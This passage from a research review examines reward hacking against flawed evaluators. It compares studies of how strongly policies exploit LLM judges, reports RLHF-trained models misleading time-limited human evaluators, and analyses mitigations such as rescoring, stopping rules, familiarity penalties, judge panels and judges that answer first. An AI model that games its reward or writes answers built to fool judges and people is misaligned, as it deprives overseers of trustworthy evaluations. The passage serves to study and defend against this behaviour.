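| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Depth, 0.5B policy | Depth, 1.5B policy | Steps, 0.5B policy | Steps, 1.5B policy |
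|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 18.7 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 17.4 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 49.4 | 44.8 |

Policies exploited a judge less deeply when its initial AUC was higher. Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth of exploitation was −0.69. Wang also calculated each judge's lead over its policy, defined as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both on a log-odds scale. The correlation between this lead and depth was only −0.30, too weak to distinguish from zero.

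The gap account predicts that a judge with a larger lead over its policy should take longer to reach a given depth. Wang tested this with two comparisons between judge-policy pairings, chosen in advance, and both results were contrary to the prediction. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the 0.5B policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 1.49 over the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the 7B judge took about 90, or 3.5 times as long. At a depth of 0.3, the 7B judge took 2.6 times as long. In the other comparison, the judge with the larger lead also reached a depth of 0.5 sooner, by a factor of 1.9.

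Each row of the table offers a more direct test because it compares policies under the same judge. If the gap account is right, the larger policy should exploit every judge more deeply. It exploited three of the four less deeply, and the small increase for the fourth disappears once Wang corrects for right answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong.

The rows also show that a judge's AUC depends partly on the policy it evaluates. Every judge had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, which would be expected if the remaining mistakes are harder to detect. Exploitation was not deeper with the larger policy, however, so the correlation of −0.69 must come mainly from differences between judges.

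Wang's data cannot formally rule out the gap account. For a given policy, a judge's lead is its AUC, converted to another scale, minus a constant, so AUC and lead rank the judges in the same order. Only comparing policies can separate the two measures, and Wang had just two. The 95% interval for the difference between the correlations of −0.69 and −0.30 runs from −0.95 to 0.00.

A judge's size reliably predicted its quality only within a model family. Policies exploited the larger judge in each family less deeply, but with the 0.5B policy, the depth of exploitation varied widely among three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters: 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

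None of these results shows what happens when the judge is clearly weaker than the policy. In 11 pairings, the judge had at least as many parameters as the policy. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B judged the 1.5B policy, but it solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with the policy's 61%, so it was smaller but not clearly weaker. The depth was 0.98 with this judge and 0.97 with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, so a wider gap could hardly have made the damage worse. Depth reached 0.3 after 18 and 17 steps with the two judges. Qwen3-0.6B also came from a different model family than the policy and used a different prompt format, and either difference could have hidden an effect of the gap.

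The policies also had little room to improve by solving more problems. Even with true rewards, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy rose by only 5.4 percentage points, and the 0.5B policy made no clear gain. When judges supplied the rewards, no pairing raised average accuracy by more than 4 points, and accuracy fell from 33% to 2% when the 0.5B policy trained against a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge. The wrong answers that fooled the judges contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

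### Changing only the judge or only the policy

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that a judge must be much stronger than the policy for training to succeed. They trained the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B, against different judges and measured its average accuracy on five mathematics competitions. Accuracy was 35.2% before training, 38.8% after training against a judge identical to the policy, and 41.9% with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as judge. The better judge produced a better policy, but this fits the judge account as well as it fits the gap account.

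Two of their other results suggest that the size gap between judge and policy is a poor guide to how much the judge improves the policy. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters raised the policy's accuracy only to 35.7%, less than a judge identical to the policy did. For the 32-billion-parameter judge, the effect of extra training depended on whose answers it practiced grading. Compared with no extra training, practice on the policy's own answers raised the policy's final accuracy to 43.4%, while practice on answers from Llama or a larger Qwen model lowered it to 41.1% and 40.4%, respectively.

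In their story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues paired one policy with judges of different sizes and, separately, trained policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge. When this judge answered immediately, larger policies produced stories with higher gold ratings. When it reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak gold rating but declined earliest. It peaked after about 130 steps, compared with about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, at about 460 steps.

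The 8-billion-parameter policy's earlier decline is some of the best evidence that a stronger language model can exploit a given judge sooner. However, a larger model may also change more with each step, so this policy could have undergone as much optimization by its peak as the smaller ones had by theirs. Raychev and colleagues did not pair it with a larger judge, which might have delayed the decline.

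In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that did not reason soon exploited them. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with the gold evaluator, which was also a language model, but partly because they wrote answers that deceive LLM judges in general.

An older study changed only the policy, as a test of the gap account requires. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game, using nine reward formulas that each captured the true goal imperfectly. With five of them, more capable agents did worse on the true goal, and in four cases their behavior changed abruptly above a certain network size. In one simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway and earned reward for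 high average speed, although the true goal was short journeys. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the joining cars altogether, which raised the average speed of the many cars already on the highway and left the others stuck.

These results show that a more capable policy can do more damage when the evaluator stays equally bad, but no such damage appeared with the other four formulas. The evidence from language models is also mixed. Gao and colleagues found nearly the same gap between score and quality for policies of two sizes, and Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger coding models.

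A policy's existing tendencies may matter more than its general capability. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied several kinds of worthless answer that LLM judges sometimes accept. They fine-tuned a small policy to produce each kind at a chosen rate. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, multiplying that rate by the judge's acceptance rate correctly predicted which kind the policy would exploit first, while the acceptance rate alone did so in only 6. Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy usually got wrong, which suggests that a more capable policy might have exploited the judges less.

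Lyu and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be a misleading guide to whether policies will exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted some kinds of worthless answer far more often, but these answers were too rare at first to affect its accuracy.

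### People with limited time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a model can also make people worse at evaluating its outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two versions of a reward model, one trained on human judgments of the same kind of task and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. A program earned reward if it passed the two simplest available tests, which resembled the checks that people wrote themselves.

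The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to evaluate outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes per program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of reward | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate after training |
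|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, although the models were hardly more accurate. The evaluators had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. Errors in the reward therefore caused most of the damage, even though the models never trained on these evaluators' own verdicts.

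The study did not vary the evaluators' ability, so it cannot compare the two accounts. But its results suggest that a policy can exploit an evaluator without being more capable than it. People without time limits had established the correct answers to the questions, so the evaluators' weakness may have come largely from haste. Wang's policies also exploited judges that were better at mathematics than the policies were, and in Zhou's self-play experiments the policy and the judge were the same model.

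### A design that could separate the accounts

The table compares what each study varied and why it cannot settle the dispute.

| Study | Policies | Evaluators | Was the evaluator weaker? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | One | One, in standard and weakened form | Yes, after early training | Weakening the judge also widened the gap |
| Wang | Two | Eight judges | Not clearly | Too few policies, with little room to improve |
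| Raychev and colleagues | Four sizes | Five sizes, two kinds of judge | In some pairings, by size | One side varied at a time, with a learned gold evaluator |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | One in the test of the gap | Judges of the same size or larger | No | The policy never changed |
| Pan and colleagues | Many levels of capability | Nine fixed formulas | Not applicable | A formula has no capability to compare |
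| Wen and colleagues | One per task | People with time limits | Not clearly | The evaluators' ability did not vary |

A decisive experiment would train several policies against each of several judges, including some that solve far fewer problems than any of the policies. Existing models can differ this much. In Elasky and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash solved one fifth as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Damage that grew as the policy improved under the same judge would support the gap account, while damage that depended only on the judge would support the judge account.

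The experiment would need to measure the skill of policies and judges in the same way, such as by the share of problems they solve. It would also need to measure each judge's AUC both on a fixed set of answers and on each policy's own answers, to separate the judge's general quality from the difficulty of judging a particular policy. It would be particularly useful to compare two judges that have the same AUC on a policy's answers but differ in their ability to solve the problems. If the policy exploited the less able judge more, the skill gap between policy and judge would matter in a way that AUC does not capture.

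The problems should have checkable answers so that the policies cannot fool the gold evaluator. Training each policy with true rewards as well would show how much it could have improved. The judges must not accept so many wrong answers that the damage is near its maximum in every pairing. Larger policies may learn faster, so the experiment should compare policies at equal judge scores as well as after equal numbers of steps. Using models from one family, then repeating the experiment with another, would keep differences in style from being mistaken for differences in capability. Three policies, three judges and four runs per pairing would take 36 training runs per family, plus the runs with true rewards. Wang made 42 runs with judges, but the policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

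## Selection rules and checks that reduce the damage

A developer who must use a flawed evaluator can still choose how many candidates to draw, how to pick among them and how to check the winner. Which choice helps most depends on whether the evaluator's errors are one-off or persistent, whether they occur mostly on unusual answers, and whether other evaluators share them.

### Scoring the winner again

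The check that needs the least compute is to evaluate the winner a second time and report only the second score. Selection favors answers whose first scores were raised by one-off errors. The second evaluation has a new one-off error, which averages zero because it played no part in the selection, but it repeats any error the evaluator makes every time it scores that answer.

Suppose, as in the earlier training example, that true quality and persistent error each have a variance of 1 and one-off error has a variance of 2. With 16 candidates, the winner's first score averages 3.53 above the mean. Each component contributes in proportion to its variance, so 0.88 of this lead comes from true quality, 0.88 from persistent error and 1.77 from one-off error. The winner's second score averages 1.77 above the mean. Rescoring therefore removes two thirds of the overstatement, but the reported lead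 is still twice the real one.

A second evaluation helps only if it differs from the first in whatever caused the error. Rescoring therefore achieves nothing with a reward model that always gives the same answer the same score. In Hu and Tang's instruction-rewriting loops, testing on 600 new questions gave an unbiased result, but reusing the original 16 would have preserved any chance error from that set of questions.

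Scoring only the winner a second time cannot change which answer wins. The developer could score all 16 candidates twice and select on the average, which would raise the winner's true lead from 0.88 to 1.02. Scoring them many more times would bring the lead close to its limit of 1.25, because averaging does not remove persistent error. But rescoring every candidate takes at least 16 extra evaluations instead of one, and the new scores no longer give an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality because they were used to select it.

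Test questions present the same trade-off, since a question that helps select a prompt cannot also give an unbiased measure of it. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reuse a limited pool of questions by splitting it many times. Once a search has produced a shortlist of prompts or programs, their method, SIREN, weights the candidates by their scores on one part of the pool, measures the weighted mix on the other part, and averages the results over many splits. Its confidence intervals account for each question's influence on both the weights and the measurements. In tests on eleven open-weight models, using SIREN changed some conclusions about whether tuned prompts were better than the default ones.

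SIREN's guarantees require the prompts' weights to change smoothly with their scores, so they don't generally cover the usual practice of picking the top scorer. In the main experiments, each weight was proportional to e raised to the power of the prompt's score, which lay between 0 and 1. Two prompts with accuracies of 70% and 60% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reported figure would then describe a nearly even mix of the two, while a developer would probably deploy only the better one.

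### Confidence intervals for a winner

Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2024) shows how to correct a winner's estimate without the new data or prior that other corrections need. One of their methods accounts for the option having won. If errors are independent and normal, the winner's score follows a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score, because a lower score would have lost. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median of this cut-off curve.

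Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the winner scores 2.5. If the runner-up scored 0.5, the corrected estimate is 2.47, a negligible change. If the runner-up scored 2.0, the corrected estimate is 1.43. Narrow wins also produce very wide confidence intervals. With a runner-up at 2.4, the lower end of the 95% interval is about −34, because a score just above the runner-up's is almost equally compatible with a wide range of low true values. Andrews and his coauthors therefore also propose a hybrid interval, which limits the width by combining this method with an interval wide enough to cover all the options at once.

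The method requires an estimate of how large the errors are. If that estimate comes from scoring the same answer repeatedly, the interval will describe the answer's long-run average score, which still includes any persistent error.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that methods of this kind correct the estimate but cannot make an ineffective choice effective. They study rules for assigning treatments to people, which analysts test on records of past treatments, and propose taking that test into account when choosing a rule. If a rule differs greatly from past practice, few of the records show what it would have done, so the test is noisy. Their method calculates the best available combinations of expected benefit and statistical significance. The rule most likely to produce a significant result makes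 only small changes to past practice, and any rule with a higher expected benefit is less likely to produce one.

### Deciding when to stop drawing

When the highest scores belong mostly to overrated answers, drawing fewer candidates improves the choice itself. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Yano and colleagues turned their crossover formula into a stopping rule that works on one problem at a time and needs no correct answers:

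1. Draw and score at least 32 answers.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers.
3. If the lower distribution is more spread out, calculate the crossover n* at which the best wrong answer should catch up with the best correct one.
4. Stop if n* is no larger than the number of answers drawn so far, and otherwise draw more and repeat.

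The table shows the rule's effect with a budget of 8,192 draws. The declining problems are those on which Yano and colleagues saw accuracy fall as they drew more samples.

| Reward model | Declining problems, no stopping | Declining problems, with stopping | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with stopping | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 3.7% | 7.9% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 27.6% |
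| Skywork, 4 billion | 17.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21.0% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 4.9% | 8.6% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 RB2, 8 billion | 5.7% | 11.6% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32.0% |

On the declining problems, the rule recovered between 29% and 44% of the accuracy that best-of-n lost after 32 draws. It probably did not recover more partly because accuracy can peak long before the crossover. The clearer benefit is that the rule used less compute with almost no change in overall accuracy.

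The rule can also fail when wrong answers have the higher mean score, as they did for 11% of the problems, because it then treats them as the correct ones. This does harm only if the correct answers' scores also vary more, so that accuracy would have recovered with further sampling. Only 1.4% of problems met both conditions. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the means would reduce this to 0.4%, while still covering 57% of problems where stopping should help, down from 71%. However, Yano and colleagues calculated these shares from the true labels, and a mixture fitted to a few dozen unlabeled scores will sometimes separate the answers wrongly.

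### Tuning the number of candidates

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a sample of answers with known true quality to choose n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, first converts each score to its percentile u among the policy's answers, written as a number from 0 to 1. If q(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected quality of the winner is

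quality(n) = ∫ q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

HedgeTune looks for the n at which this curve is flat. One labeled sample of answers is enough to predict the result for every n, but predictions for large n depend on a few of the highest-scoring answers.

The search relies on a theorem that expected quality changes direction at most once as the number of draws, n, grows. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true quality, but it does not hold in every such case. Suppose answers are correct if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is then 41% with one draw, 63% with three, 27% with 26 and 70% with 250, after which it falls again. A search that stopped at the first flat point would choose n = 3 and miss the higher peak.

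For best-of-n, the theorem holds if q(u) has a single peak. Increasing n moves weight steadily toward higher percentiles, so expected quality follows the rises and falls of q(u) in order, sometimes smoothing them away but never adding new ones. An evaluator with one range of overrated answers at the top therefore produces the familiar single rise and fall. If there are several such ranges, expected quality may rise and fall more than once.

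Khalaf and colleagues also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one test, the evaluator was accurate except among the top-scoring 5% of answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave true quality about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. With 50 candidates, ordinary best-of-n picks an answer from the misjudged 5% about 92% of the time, so a smaller n would probably have captured some of this gain with less computation.

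They also tested 44-million-parameter reward models trained on a larger model's preferences. In cases where the quality of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, soft selection with a tuned λ reached the same peak quality. In cases where the evaluator was misleading at every n, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the evaluator.

HedgeTune mainly needs a trusted measure of quality for the calibration sample, such as a better evaluator that takes more resources to run. Any error in that measure carries over into the chosen n. A single n also cannot suit every prompt. In Yano and colleagues' data, tuning on the average would have favored the largest n, even though performance collapsed on some problems. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty limits optimization pressure in a similar way and has the same weakness when one setting applies to all prompts.

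### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Drawing fewer candidates loses good answers along with overrated ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead keep a large pool and lower the scores of answers that look unlike the policy's usual output. Reward models are more likely to misjudge unfamiliar answers, so this penalty is a remedy for extremal Goodhart.

The method, called caution, trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The predictor trains only on ordinary answers sampled from the policy, without any labels for correctness. It should then predict well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones, so the size of its error indicates how unusual an answer is. The adjusted score is

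adjusted score = score − λ × (prediction error)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards a reinforcement learning agent for reaching situations that a predictor handles badly, so that it explores.

Yu and colleagues drew n answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B, with n up to 512, and selected among them with a public reward model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers at each method's best n and at n = 512.

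| Problems | Score alone, best n | Score alone, n = 512 | Penalty alone, best n | Penalty alone, n = 512 | Score and penalty, best n | Score and penalty, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.9% | 22.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

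On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. A developer would need some known correct answers to discover this.

The penalty measures familiarity rather than quality. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first. The prompt required the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues think the long answer looked unfamiliar partly because it did not follow that format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which a simple rule could also do.

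Two further tests on GSM8K show what makes the penalty work. When the predictor was trained to reproduce the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features about twice as accurately as small ones but gave slightly worse selections, apparently because they also learned to handle unusual answers, where the penalty depends on the predictor making errors.

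Caution does not correct familiar mistakes. If the policy often makes a plausible error that the evaluator accepts, that error will get a high score and a small penalty. The method can also reject a correct answer that uses a rare approach. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved that a penalty proportional to noise can fail at every strength, which suggests that there may be no single λ that suits every pool of candidates. Yu and colleagues tested caution only for selection, not for training. If training made an overrated kind of answer common, a predictor refitted to the policy's new outputs would come to treat that kind of answer as familiar.

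### Average quality or win rate

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n needs replacing if the developer chooses n well. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues judge a method by the average true quality of the answers it returns. They assume that the evaluator's squared error is small on average over the original policy's answers, and prove that best-of-n can still fall short of the best achievable result. They also propose a version that keeps the selected answers close to the original distribution. This version achieves the best result and does not get worse as n grows.

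Using different measures of performance and evaluator error, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal and that Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse. They judge a method by its win rate, the probability that its answer is better than a random answer from the original policy, counting a tie as half. They measure the evaluator's error by how often its ranking of two answers differs from their ranking by true quality.

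The measures can differ greatly when the policy rarely writes a terrible answer. Suppose it writes a disastrous answer one time in 1,000, with a true quality 1,000 points below the average, and the evaluator scores that answer above all others. This error makes the evaluator misrank only about 0.2% of random pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is excellent. With 100 candidates, however, best-of-n selects the disastrous answer about 9.5% of the time. This lowers the win rate by at most 9.5 percentage points but lowers average quality by about 95 points. The evaluator's mean squared error is also very large, so it would not count as accurate under Huang and colleagues' assumptions.

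Win rate is a natural measure when people compare chatbot answers and no meaningful numerical scale exists, but a poor one when a few answers could do serious damage. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures differ only by a constant factor, and both analyses find that best-of-n is optimal at the right n. Sriraman and Block add that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method or needed fewer samples.

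In both analyses, too large an n also does harm. Sriraman and Block therefore penalize selection that makes answers more than M times as likely as they were under the original policy. With a strict limit of M = 20, the best strategy would be to choose at random from the top-scoring 5% of answers, however many candidates the developer drew. The penalty prevents the decline at large n, but the developer must still choose how strong to make the limit.

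### Keeping only common answers

An evaluator with a small average error can still be badly wrong about a rare answer, because rare answers hardly affect the average. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore discards rare answers before using the scores. It draws n responses, keeps the answers that appear often, and submits the k of those with the highest scores. With k = 1, it returns a single answer, as best-of-n does.

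Suppose quality and scores run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator's mean squared error over the policy's answers is 0.0001. If an answer appears with probability f, its squared error times f cannot exceed this average, so its error is at most √(0.0001/f). The evaluator can therefore misjudge an answer that appears one time in 50 by at most about 0.07, but it could misjudge one that appears one time in 10,000 by 1, the full length of the scale. Best-of-n with 10,000 draws would have a 63% chance of including that rare answer, while the frequency filter would remove it.

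Di and colleagues' guarantee follows this reasoning. Let C be 1 divided by the probability of the best answer, so C = 50 if that answer appears one time in 50. Apart from constant factors, the submitted answers fall short of the best possible quality by no more than

evaluator's error on the best answer + √(mean squared error × C / k)

This limit does not depend on n once n is somewhat larger than C. The corresponding worst case for ordinary best-of-n contains n in place of C, so it worsens with more sampling. No method can improve on Best-of-Majority's limit by more than a constant factor under the same assumptions. Majority voting alone has no such guarantee because it fails even with a perfect evaluator if several wrong answers are more common than the right one. Best-of-Majority beat both majority voting and best-of-n in Di and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems.

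The filter works only where different responses can give the same answer, such as the final number in a calculation. In a set of essays or long programs, few responses give the same answer, so the filter has little to count. It also discards the right answer if the policy produces it less often than the threshold, and the developer rarely knows in advance how common the right answer is. If a common wrong answer has a high score, the mean squared error is large and the guarantee is weak.

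### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to combine several evaluators, in the hope that their mistakes differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) reported that ensembles of reward models were harder to overoptimize than single models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose each evaluator's error is the sum of a part that all of them share and an independent part of its own. If k evaluators have equal error variances, then

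variance of the average error = shared variance + own variance / k

Suppose true quality and shared error each have a variance of 1, and each evaluator's own error has a variance of 2. With 16 candidates, selection by one evaluator gains 0.88 in true quality. Averaging three evaluators' scores raises this to 1.08, but adding more evaluators can't raise it above 1.25, because averaging leaves their shared error unchanged. Averaging can remove a persistent error specific to one evaluator, which rescoring with that evaluator cannot.

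Zhou tested a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three did. The answers came from a Qwen3-4B policy, before and after it trained on its own judgments. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterward. Over three training runs, the average after training was 65%. The panel also became much worse at separating right from wrong, as the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers fell from 31 percentage points to 9.

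Shared errors were only part of the problem in this test. After training, the three judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. Even if their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer about 47% of the time, not far below the measured 55%. Shared errors mattered more on programming problems, where the judges were individually stricter. All three accepted 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

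Zhou also proves that changing the voting rule cannot solve the problem if all the judges respond to the same property, such as how plausible an answer looks. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Then the same is true of any voting rule in which an extra vote in favor never turns acceptance into rejection, including majority voting, unanimity and a threshold on the average. When training makes wrong answers more plausible, none of these rules can accept fewer of them. The proof assumes that one shared property drives the verdicts. A judge that ran the program or looked up the fact would add a different kind of evidence.

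When Zhou trained a policy with the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The false-positive rate of a larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the policy had evidently learned a way to get wrong answers past judges in general.

### Judges that solve the problem first

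Zhou's most effective remedy was to have the judge write down its own answer before making any comparison. The same Qwen3-4B model judged the trained policy's answers under two sets of instructions, and both prompts included the policy's answer. The model still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, but it accepted 1.2% when told to write down its own answer first.

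Zhou explains the difference with a limit on the false-positive rate. If a judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy

where the accuracy is the judge's own on the problems that the policy got wrong. This judge solved about 93% of such problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. A rate of 71.9% means that the answer in front of it influenced its supposedly independent calculation.

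Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about equally well. Across all 1,319 test questions, the judge then accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. A Llama judge improved similarly when it had to answer first. Zhou also trained a policy using rewards from a judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the test samples. The new reward prevented the deception, but the policy's accuracy barely changed.

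Having the judge answer first helps only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou had suppressed the policy's step-by-step reasoning, so the judge was much better at these problems than the policy. In Zhou's best-of-16 test on harder programming problems, answering first reduced the gap between the judge's pass rate and the real one from 37.8 to 22.7 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, answering first widened the gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

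A weak evaluator that answers first also rejects most of the correct answers it could not have found itself. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time and the judge solves only 20% of the problems, regardless of which ones the policy solves. The judge then accepts 20% of the correct answers. If it makes the same mistake as the policy on 5% of the policy's wrong answers, it accepts only 14% of all answers, and 86% of those are correct. If the two models share mistakes more often, and the judge accepts 40% of the wrong answers, only 43% of accepted answers are correct, down from 60% before selection. This is within Zhou's limit, because a judge with 20% accuracy can have a false-positive rate as high as 80%.

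Training on such verdicts would mostly reinforce answers the judge could already produce. To reward a policy for solving problems beyond the judge's ability, the judge needs evidence it can check without solving the whole problem, such as the result of running a program or a specific objection from a trained critic.
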